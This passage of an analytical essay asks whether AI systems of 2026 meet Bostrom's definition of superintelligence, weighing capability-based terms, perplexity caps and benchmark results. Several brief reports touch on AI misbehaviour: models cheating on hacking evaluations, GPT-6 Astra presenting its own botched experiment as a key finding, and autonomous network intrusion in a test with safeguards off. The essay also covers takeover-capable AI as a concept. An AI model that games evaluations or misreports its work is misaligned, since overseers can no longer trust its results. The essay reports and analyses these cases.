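The remark makes sense because no person is an expert at everything. A system that was could do things no individual expert does, simply by considering several fields at once. One of Smith's readers, who had studied number theory, offers Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. Andrew Wiles did most of the work on the proof, but it depends on an observation by Gerhard Frey, who saw that if the theorem were false, a certain kind of elliptic curve would have to exist. Frey had connected two distant parts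 of mathematics. Mathematicians now specialise so narrowly that many such connections may go unnoticed, and a system that knew every subfield would at least be able to notice them.

Someone who knows two subjects may still not see the connection between them. Many mathematicians before Frey knew something about both Fermat's problem and elliptic curves. A system could conceivably pass an expert's examination in every field and still have few ideas that crossed between fields. It would be extremely useful, but it would be more like a group of good specialists than a mind that greatly exceeds theirs.

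The remark is also conditional. It is not a claim that any existing system performs at expert level across a broad set of tasks, and Genewein and colleagues themselves say that current models are not yet general enough to be AGI.

### Many fast copies

Present AI seems to have another way to qualify, through Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence. An AI company can run thousands of copies of a model, each of which reads and writes far faster than a person. Perhaps the copies together are a superintelligence even if no single copy is.

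One argument for applying the word to current AI is its speed. Bostrom imagined a speed superintelligence that could read a book in a few seconds, and Genewein and colleagues note that today's language models can take in several books in that time. But Bostrom's definition applies to a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, and running a model faster helps only with work it could eventually have done. A model that would never find the flaw in a business plan still wouldn't find it at ten thousand times the speed.

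There was evidence of such gaps as recently as autumn 2025. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argued then that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are worse at applying what they have learned to new situations. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, but anyone who calls them speed superintelligences still needs to show that the gap has closed across nearly all kinds of thinking, which speed alone can't show.

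The outside world also limits what fast thinking can achieve. Smith describes an experiment in which OpenAI's model GPT-5 chose tests for an automated biology laboratory and used the results to choose more, until the cost of producing a protein had fallen by 40%. A human researcher might try 20 to 30 combinations in a good month, according to a commentator he quotes, while this system tried 6,000 in each round, which would take a person twenty years at 25 a month. However, much of that advantage came from the laboratory's machinery, which a human scientist could also have used. Faster thinking also doesn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

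The case looks more promising when it rests on the number of AI systems, because software is easy to copy. Genewein and colleagues point out that a copy can include everything the original has learned, and that copies of one model can share what they learn afterwards. They also estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. If that growth continued for ten years, effective computing power would increase ten-billion-fold. A company able to run a million copies of a model today could then run ten quadrillion, more than the seven quadrillion inhabitants of Bostrom's MegaEarth.

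But MegaEarth gets its geniuses from the variety among its people. Copies of one model don't vary in this way, so if the original isn't an Einstein, making more of it won't produce one. They also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that $n$ copies each estimate some quantity, that their errors are equally large on average, and that the correlation between any two copies' errors is $\rho$. Averaging their answers is then as good as averaging this many independent estimates:

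$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If the errors of a thousand AI copies have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their estimates is only about as accurate as averaging two independent estimates, or about ten if the correlation is 0.1. Companies can reduce the correlation by giving copies different instructions, tools or training, but adding more identical copies barely improves accuracy.

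Copies are much more valuable when a computer can recognise a correct answer. If each independent attempt at a proof has one chance in a thousand of succeeding, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and five thousand have a chance above 99%. A proof checker can discard the failures. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Smith quotes, describes how AI can try twenty techniques on each of a thousand problems and keep the solutions it finds. Much of programming works similarly, but there is no comparable way to identify the best of five thousand peace treaties.

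The argument from running many copies of a model is strongest in fields where people can split up the work and check it easily. In those fields, a large group of copies may well be a domain-specific superintelligence. The argument fails for general superintelligence, which requires breadth, because copying a model doesn't add abilities it lacks.

VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says a threshold "has clearly been crossed", but adds that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. Bostrom's phrase "any intellect" allows for mixed groups, so a laboratory of mathematicians and their AI might count as a collective superintelligence sooner than the AI would alone. That would be a reasonable use of his category, but it isn't what most people understand by the claim that AI has become superintelligent.

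### What companies have meant by it

AI companies first used the word in a strict sense. In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including its chief executive Sam Altman, published a statement on governing superintelligence, which they described as AI dramatically more capable than even AGI. In July the company started a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said in the announcement that it had chosen "superintelligence" over "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability. *What Does It Mean to Be Super?* (Zinner 2026) links to that announcement as an example of how leading laboratories now describe their goal.

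Sutskever, who had jointly led the superalignment team, left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. that June. Its founders said that safe superintelligence would be the company's only goal and product, but their launch statement didn't define the term. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever described a system like an exceptionally bright teenager, which would start out knowing little but could learn to do any job. His description concerns how well a system learns, while Bostrom's definition concerns how well it performs, so a system could fit Sutskever's description before it had learned enough to meet Bostrom's definition.

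Meta gave the word a much more everyday meaning. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, set up Meta Superintelligence Labs under Wang in June 2025, when Fortune (2025) noted that the term had no agreed formal definition. A month later he described "personal superintelligence", which would help people pursue their own goals and be better friends. A second article in Fortune (2025) called this mission "strangely small" compared with those of rival companies. Business Today (2026) reports that Wang told a summit in India in February 2026 that personal superintelligence would be less like a tool and more like a personalised digital partner. An assistant could do all of this without outperforming a human at any of it.

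Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft announced "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025, meaning very advanced AI that always serves people, stays within limits they set and often specialises in one area, such as medical diagnosis. The specialised systems would be close to Bostrom's domain-specific superintelligences. The rest of Suleyman's definition concerns what the AI is for, which Bostrom leaves out, so a mind that wanted to harm everyone could be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

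In October 2026 some companies used "SI" where they would previously have written "AI". The Korean article *AI 대신 SI* ("SI instead of AI") (Moon Young-soo, 2026) reports that SpaceX made the change in its third-quarter report and that a letter to Microsoft's shareholders used the new term eight times. Amazon and Alphabet kept "AI" when they presented their results. Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that its humanoid robot wasn't yet using any advanced "AI or SI", so it is unclear whether he thought the two were different. He also said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). These companies renamed what they were already selling, so the new names are not expert testimony that the products had become superintelligent.

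### What is supposed to be arriving

Wang's statement in November was about capability, but it is hard to tell how much capability he meant. The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) describes the systems he had in mind as able to surpass top humans in science, problem-solving and technology. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes him on superintelligence that is "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". AI could reach the lower level in 2027 and take decades to reach the higher one, or never reach it.

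His reasons fit the lower level better. Lichtenberg reports that Wang thinks models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research, and that the remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". But know-how in many domains is a large part of what Bostrom's definition requires. For example, a brilliant newcomer who doesn't know how a chip factory works doesn't greatly exceed the performance of the people who run one.

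After a backlash, Wang wrote that the path to superintelligence "is not inevitable". He pointed out that Meta had delayed a model for months and that Zuckerberg wanted most computing power to serve customers instead of going to AI that improves itself. Wang's forecast therefore depends partly on what companies and governments decide.

According to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), some experts also think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI. In July 2026 Altman said "We are now, like, in the singularity", which Riemer and Peter (2026) dispute in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. Even if he was right, his remark would describe how fast AI is improving, not how good it has become, because a singularity usually means a period of runaway technological progress.

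Genewein and colleagues are more cautious about the same feedback loop. They explain that if better AI speeds up AI research, the growth rate could keep rising, which in theory leads to infinite growth in finite time. Real processes usually meet some obstacle long before that, and growth then levels off into an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows where the obstacles lie for automated AI research, because it has only just begun. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop at around human level, at least for large groups of systems, but they don't give a date for ASI.

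A forecast that superintelligence will arrive soon is a good reason to prepare for it, but gives little support for calling present AI superintelligent. Wang's warning alarmed readers because they took him to mean something that didn't exist yet. If the systems of early 2026 were already superintelligent, as Smith holds, superintelligence had arrived months before Wang wrote, and he would have needed another word for what he was warning about.

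## The case for describing capabilities instead

Wang could have avoided the problem by saying what he expected AI to do. If he had predicted that by 2028 a single program would design and run drug trials at half the usual cost, people could have debated that prediction and eventually checked it. Supporters of the third position want everyone to describe capabilities this specifically and drop the word "superintelligence". Many of them expect AI to become far more capable than people, but they think the word makes it harder to explain why that would be dangerous.

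### Risk without "intelligence"

The usual argument for catastrophic risk from AI is that developers are on course to build systems with very general capabilities, and that such systems would probably outcompete or overpower people. Since 2023 some safety researchers have pointed out that both claims can be made without the word "intelligence". The evidence that AI is becoming more general is the record of what successive models could do. The evidence that more capable groups dominate less capable ones is partly historical. Humans, for example, drove other species extinct because language and technology let them reshape the world.

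These researchers would therefore say "superhuman capabilities" or "super-competence" when the subject is catastrophe. People who hear "intelligence" often start debating whether a machine can be conscious or really understand anything, but neither question matters much if the machine can empty a bank's accounts. They also tend to picture mathematical ability, although an AI that was good at politics might be better able to take power. A scientist who wants to know whether a model understands language still has good reason to talk about intelligence.

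"Superintelligence" also covers an enormous range, from an AI a few versions better than today's to a "Jupiter brain", an imaginary AI with a giant planet's worth of computing power. People who argue about what "a superintelligence" could do may have very different machines in mind. Describing an AI by its capabilities at least leads people to ask what it is capable of. But someone still has to name the capability, because the phrase "superhuman capabilities" is too vague when even a pocket calculator has a superhuman capability.

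### Six terms for officials

People who brief governments on extreme risks from AI have mostly chosen among six terms: "frontier AI", "advanced AI", "general-purpose AI", "AGI", "transformative AI" and "superintelligence".

"Frontier AI" means the most capable models at a given time. The term suits rules aimed at whatever the leading companies release next, but a model can leave the frontier without becoming safer. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the hacking ability of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A law that covered only frontier models would stop applying to an ability at about the time that ability became freely available.

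"Advanced AI" is plain and neutral, but the speaker has to explain how advanced. "General-purpose AI" covers both the chatbots of 2023 and anything people might later call AGI, so it works for a rule about all of them but doesn't distinguish between them. "AGI" sounds more speculative, and many people associate it with the companies trying to build it.

"Transformative AI" and "superintelligence" are probably the worst terms to use with non-specialists. The first is jargon, and the second sounds to many people like science fiction. "Superintelligence" is the only one of the terms that makes clear the speaker means something well beyond human ability. But a system could be extremely dangerous without being much smarter than people, and an official who has learned to worry about superintelligence might overlook such a system.

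### Specific goals for research

People who worry less about catastrophe also call for more specific language. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers should pursue many precisely stated goals instead of one vague one. They criticize AGI, particularly as a research goal, and mention superintelligence only as one of several related concepts that people dispute for similar reasons.

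"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" argues that talk of AGI worsens six "traps." Researchers who use the same word wrongly assume that they share a goal. Vague goals lead to experiments that nobody could refute. People present political and ethical choices as purely technical. They adopt goals because of money or luck. They use the promise of a "general" tool to put off deciding what it is for. And they leave out the communities and academic disciplines that the work affects.

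One example is OpenAI, which publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Reports in December 2024 suggested that its agreement with Microsoft used a different test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI once its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A limited product might pass that test because it was very popular, and a brilliant system might fail it because the company gave it away.

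The word "general" causes similar trouble. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things it can mean in machine learning, including already doing many tasks, being trainable for any task, and handling data unlike the training data. A hospital that buys a "general" assistant needs to know which of these it is getting.

Their recommendation to be specific applies to superintelligence without much change, but the one to have many goals is harder to apply because most people who warn about superintelligence aren't proposing it as a goal. Someone who wants AI research to be as varied as possible may still need a name for a system they think nobody should build.

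Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider whether a better definition of AGI would be enough. They credit Morris and colleagues with separating several disagreements that earlier definitions mixed together, and they admit they can't rule out a definition that avoids the traps. But they think "intelligence" and "generality" would keep their cultural associations however carefully researchers defined them. If so, a careful definition of superintelligence would have the same problem.

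### The main substitutes

Some proposed substitutes are new labels with more detailed definitions, while others are measurements.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In 2020 his colleague Ajeya Cotra made this more precise, defining it as software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast. If growth rose from 3% to 30% a year, the economy would double in under three years instead of about 23. Because this definition is about effects, many narrow systems could meet it together. Oddly, it would exclude an AI that killed everyone, since that would not raise economic growth.

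Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, preferred "powerful AI" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* because he thought "AGI" had become too associated with science fiction and hype. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Such a system would come close to Bostrom's chapter 3 definition and might well meet it. Amodei changed the label more than the threshold, but he specified whom the system should be compared with, how fast it would run and how independently it would work, which Bostrom had left open.

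"Takeover-capable AI" names the danger directly. So does an older term, "prepotent AI", from a 2020 paper by Andrew Critch and David Krueger. It means AI whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that humanity couldn't stop. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) welcomed the distinction between prepotent and superintelligent AI. A system could be prepotent without being superintelligent, because even a fairly stupid one might be unstoppable if it spread fast enough.

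*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, uses "superhuman coder" for AI that matches a company's best engineer at the coding involved in AI research but works 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has engineers, using 5% of its computing power. A December 2025 model from the same forecasters instead uses "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff. A superhuman AI researcher must also be good at deciding which experiments to try.

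AI companies use their own capability thresholds to decide when a model needs more protection, and they can do this without deciding whether the model is superintelligent. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". SecurityWeek reports that when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the company said the model needed additional safeguards before release.

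METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance that the model completes a task is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a skilled person needs, $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose that $h$ is 10 hours and $\beta$ is 1. The model then succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of two and a half hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about six minutes. A claim that AI "can do ten-hour tasks" could therefore describe a system that nobody would trust alone for ten minutes.

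AISI uses time horizons to measure hacking ability. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or less than threefold growth a year. The newer figure assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. AISI has found that raising such limits changes how capable models look and how fast they seem to improve, so a time horizon means little unless the token limit is also given.

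| Substitute | What it measures | Who uses it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Effect on society or economic growth | Open Philanthropy, some forecasters | Which abilities cause the effect |
| Powerful AI | Expertise, independence, speed and number of copies | Amodei | These may arrive years apart |
| Takeover-capable AI | Whether AI could take control from humanity | Some safety researchers | Lesser harms; nobody can test it directly |
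| Superhuman coder or researcher | Skill, speed and cost in AI development | The *AI 2027* forecasters | Abilities outside AI development |
| Company thresholds | Particular dangerous abilities | OpenAI and other developers | Dangers the company didn't list |
| Time horizon | Length of task at a set reliability | METR, AISI | Work that is hard to score |

None of these is a synonym for "superintelligence". A cheap enough AI could speed up economic growth tenfold without outdoing the best people at anything.

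### A result stated in full

A good capability description names the task, who or what the system is compared with, the margin, how much human help the system has, the conditions and the cost. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) comes close. Zero Energy is a simulated company network. The headline result for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra breaks down as follows.

| Element | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
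|---|---|
| Task | Break into a well-secured network with no deliberately planted way in |
| Comparator | GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time |
| Margin | Success in all 12 runs |
| Human help | None |
| Conditions | Model's safeguards off, no security team watching, some extra access at the start because of a setup error |
| Cost | About $50 of computing for the quickest run |

The conditions keep readers from concluding too much. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the result doesn't mean anyone with the public version could point it at a real company and break in. The cost also needs qualifying, because it is Thesis9's figure for the quickest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes. The other eleven runs took longer and probably cost more.

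Twelve successes out of twelve is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model with a 78% success rate would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding all twelve times. And because the headline compares GPT-6.2 Astra with another model, the result can't establish that Astra is superhuman at hacking. That would require human experts to attempt the same network with the same starting access.

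### Rewriting a forecast

Consider the sentence "Superintelligence will arrive by 2028." Even the date is ambiguous, because "by 2028" could mean before the year starts or before it ends. A forecaster who wanted to be clear might replace it with predictions such as these, all for 31 December 2028:

1. An AI system on public sale will build business software that five experienced engineers would need six months to build. In blind comparisons, customers will prefer its version at least 80% of the time. It will work from the same written specification, with the same tools and no human help, for under $20,000 a project.
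2. An AI system will diagnose newly referred hospital patients with half as many serious errors as the senior doctors who normally see them. It will have the same records and choose its own tests, which staff will carry out. Its computing will cost under $10 a patient.
3. An AI system will choose which cancer research projects to fund, and its choices will lead to twice as many effective treatments as those of the best existing committees. It will read the same applications, take no advice, and cost less than the committees do.

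These predictions are much easier to argue about. If five engineers cost $200,000 each a year, the software project would cost $500,000, so the first prediction requires the AI to be 25 times cheaper as well as better. Someone who thinks that unlikely can say which part they think is wrong.

A forecaster can also give each prediction its own probability, say 90% for software, 60% for diagnosis and 25% for research funding. The chance that all three come true is then at most 25%, and it would be 13.5% if they were independent. Bostrom's definition covers virtually all domains, so a confident forecast of superintelligence requires confidence about the hardest of them. People impressed by AI's programming can easily forget this when they just use the word "superintelligence".

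Rewording can't fix the third prediction. A new cancer treatment usually takes more than a decade to develop and test, so nobody will know by the end of 2028 whether the AI chose well. The forecaster could instead ask whether the projects the AI chose produced promising laboratory results within a year, but that would test a different, narrower skill. Judgement about distant consequences is one of the main things people want from a superintelligence, and it is among the hardest to test.

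### What a list leaves out

The most serious objection to capability descriptions is that a list of abilities can miss whatever produces them. Evaluators test only the abilities they have thought of, so a model that does well on every listed task might also be able to do many others. Someone who knew the model was generally intelligent would expect that. Bostrom's list of six superpowers has the same limitation.

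Listing capabilities also makes them look separable. A listener who is warned about an AI highly capable of deception may reasonably ask why anyone would build one. Several companies are trying to build AI that is highly capable of everything, and deception comes along with other skills. A program that learns to play a game well may learn to feint, and a model that predicts what people will say and do has much of what it needs to mislead them. The word "intelligence" suggests this connection, while "capabilities" could equally refer to the strength of a robot's arm. Some people therefore prefer to vary their wording, adding terms such as "cognitive ability" or "general problem-solving ability". A listener who follows the argument in one wording but not another can then ask about the difference.

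A capability description can include general ability. For example, an evaluator could give a system a kind of task it has never seen, allow it a week to learn, and compare it with people who had the same week. Tests can also allow for solutions that the evaluators didn't plan. AISI didn't plant a route into Zero Energy, so the models had to find their own.

Evaluators can also get decent evidence of breadth by sampling, without testing every task. Suppose they draw 60 tasks at random from a large catalogue of human work, after the developer has finished the system, and it beats the experts on every one. A system that could beat the experts on only 95% of the catalogue would have less than a 5% chance of doing that. But because the catalogue contains only work that humans do, this method wouldn't find abilities that no person has ever had, like those Bostrom imagined for quality superintelligence.

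### New words, new associations

Substitute terms also have their own associations. "Frontier" appeals to some people in Washington, where it recalls President Kennedy's "New Frontier", but reminds others of colonialism. The industry has adopted it too, so critics who use it may sound friendlier to AI companies than they intend. "Powerful AI" could frighten a government into regulating AI or excite it into racing to build it. "Transformative AI" is ambiguous, because people have used it both for a particular system and for a general state of the world.

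Full sentences describing capabilities, such as the prediction about business software, are harder to use as branding because they are too long for a company's sign. But people will keep abbreviating them for the same reason.

Complaining about terminology seems worthwhile, though some people consider it pointless. Lawyers and scientists write precisely when a contract or an experiment depends on it, even if they are as loose as anyone else in lectures and letters. Capability descriptions have the best chance of catching on where vagueness can cause serious problems, such as in safety thresholds, treaties and bets.

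### Perplexity as a limit

Once a number determines what a company may do, the company has a reason to manipulate it. AI systems can also spoil a measurement. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

A proposal from OpenAI shows how hard it is to choose the number. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model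 IQ". They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it hasn't seen before and, at each step, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If $p_i$ is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

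$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. The logarithm of perplexity is the "loss" that developers try to reduce during pretraining, when a model learns from a huge quantity of text.

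OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI merely harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a good predictor can store likely text in very few bits. Genewein and colleagues also suggested compression as a way to measure systems beyond human level.

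The scores Pachocki published for OpenAI's models had changed sharply. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. A regulator who tracked only how much computing power companies used could miss part of such a change, because better methods get more out of the same hardware. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

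Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool, but writes that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit and that a complete system for pacing AI would need to make up for them. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, so it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as solving scientific problems and writing code, and is rewarded for doing well. A company that had reached a perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning.

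In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight models with the same underlying perplexity. Their scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose 52% as fast as those of the leading open-weight models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same held for the most advanced closed models, a cap on perplexity would at best cut the speed of progress roughly in half. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, especially once a cap gave companies a reason to put all their effort into other methods.

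A limit also reverses the usual incentive to cheat. Companies normally want high test scores, so they might train on the answers. Under a cap on perplexity, they would want their models to look worse at predicting text. For instance, a company could leave much of its best code out of pretraining and teach the model to program afterwards.

Perplexity is also weak for this purpose because it contains no comparison with people. Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI exceeds human ability, but Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models were already better than humans at predicting the next token. By that comparison, AI passed people long before it could break into a company network. Someone would still have to work out what a model with a given perplexity can do and test people on the same tasks.

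## How the systems of 2026 measure against each clause

Comparisons of people and AI systems on the same tasks settle part of the dispute. By late 2026, AI had proved theorems that every mathematician who tried had failed to prove, yet the best models still couldn't do the everyday work of a research institute to the standard it expects of its staff. Many writers call such uneven capabilities "jagged". Whether they amount to superintelligence in Bostrom's 2014 sense depends on how large a lead the definition requires, how many fields the lead has to cover, which humans AI has to outperform, and what counts as one intellect.

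### "Greatly exceeds"

The largest lead is in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, calls it almost certainly the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

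TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes the proof as unreadable to humans. It runs to more than 250,000 pages, which would take nearly seven years to read at a hundred pages a day. A 76,000-line version, less than a two-hundredth as long, appeared on 25 November. The length doesn't count against Claude if the task was to find a correct proof. It matters more if doing mathematics includes explaining to other mathematicians why a theorem is true.

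In the account that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So the proof is strong evidence of what Claude can do when an expert number theorist directs it, and weaker evidence of what it would have done given only the problem.

OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, is comparable in importance. It implies two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture only in 2025. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October and translated it into Lean the next day. People could hardly have translated such a proof by hand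 in a day, so the models must have done most of the translation. The dates don't show who chose the problem or suggested the method.

Guidance is much less of an issue for the results that OpenAI released on 6 October. As Mowshowitz explains in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, about 9%. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer could check. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. "Solutions or progress" is a broad category, but if only a tenth of the 372 were complete solutions that specialists cared about, that would still be 37, as many as a productive mathematician might publish in fifteen years.

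A 9% success rate is low, but superintelligence is measured against people, who had solved none of these problems. This comparison is slightly unfair to people, because a list of open problems leaves out every problem that mathematicians have already solved, including any that the model would have failed. A fairer test would give both sides problems that were unsolved on a certain date and count how many each had solved a year later. AI would probably win by a wide margin, because no mathematician can attempt 4,000 problems in a year, but the margin would be smaller than 372 to nothing.

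These results justify calling AI a domain-specific superintelligence in theorem proving. The vagueness of "greatly" hardly matters here, because the best mathematicians had failed for decades or longer to solve the hardest problems AI solved, and no individual could produce this many results.

Other impressive results are harder to judge because they lack a human comparison. OpenAI used GPT-6.2 to design proteins that would attach to five chosen targets, with specialised biology models helping to supply the sequences and pick candidates. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, reports that 35 of the 322 proteins tested, about 11%, attached to their targets. That success rate is useful because a laboratory may need only one protein that works. If every design had an independent 11% chance, testing 20 of them would give about a 90% chance of at least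 one success. But the rate doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 exceeds human protein designers, let alone greatly exceeds them. Establishing that would require comparing its results with those of a team of specialists who designed proteins for the same five targets with the same software. The UK's test of hacking on a simulated network also lacks a human comparison.

### "Virtually all domains of interest"

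To find out whether AI is superhuman at nearly everything, an evaluator should look for things it does badly. The ARC-AGI-3 test does this by putting players in unfamiliar, game-like environments where they must work out what to do. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment, while the leading AI models scored under 1%.

Eight months later, most of that gap had closed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

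The adapted setup preserves a model's reasoning from one step to the next. MindStudio, a software company, argues that this isn't inherently unfair if the product customers use does the same, but that it spoils comparisons with models tested the ordinary way. The adapted score seems more relevant to Bostrom's definition, because people who take the test can remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and the definition concerns how well a system performs, regardless of how it is built.

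Even so, a perfect score on a test that humans can complete shows only that AI has caught up. On OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize says the earlier GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which he treats as effectively matching human performance. According to MindStudio, the ARC Prize team doesn't regard a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

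Video games show a similar pattern. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs. However, they won at the base difficulty, which experienced players usually raise.

#### Ordinary professional work

The systems do less well on paid work. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, tested whether models could replace its own staff. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They call this "still a failed task" because Epoch would have rejected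 or sent back every piece of work.

The models did better at well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A competent researcher might also allow too little text at first but would be expected to notice the mistake. Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch's house style and still produced a cluttered graphic, while a human designer drew a clean, simple chart.

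Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models in November, including the two that led Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities, and none met the employee standard either.

Epoch's test somewhat understates how much of the institute's work AI can do. Fable 5.1 could usually draw an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and partly automated it. If Epoch keeps doing this, models could continue to fail the test while doing more and more of the institute's work. But the definition requires AI to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains, and Epoch's employees regularly do the remaining tasks, which are not especially hard.

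The Remote Labor Index covers a broader sample of work, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, meaning that its work was at least as good as the professional's on about one project in six. The best AI scored 2.5% when the index came out. Fable 5 dates from June 2026, so the models of December would probably do better. They would still need a far higher score to reach "virtually all", and the index gives full credit for matching the professional, which the definition doesn't.

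#### Long projects and other people

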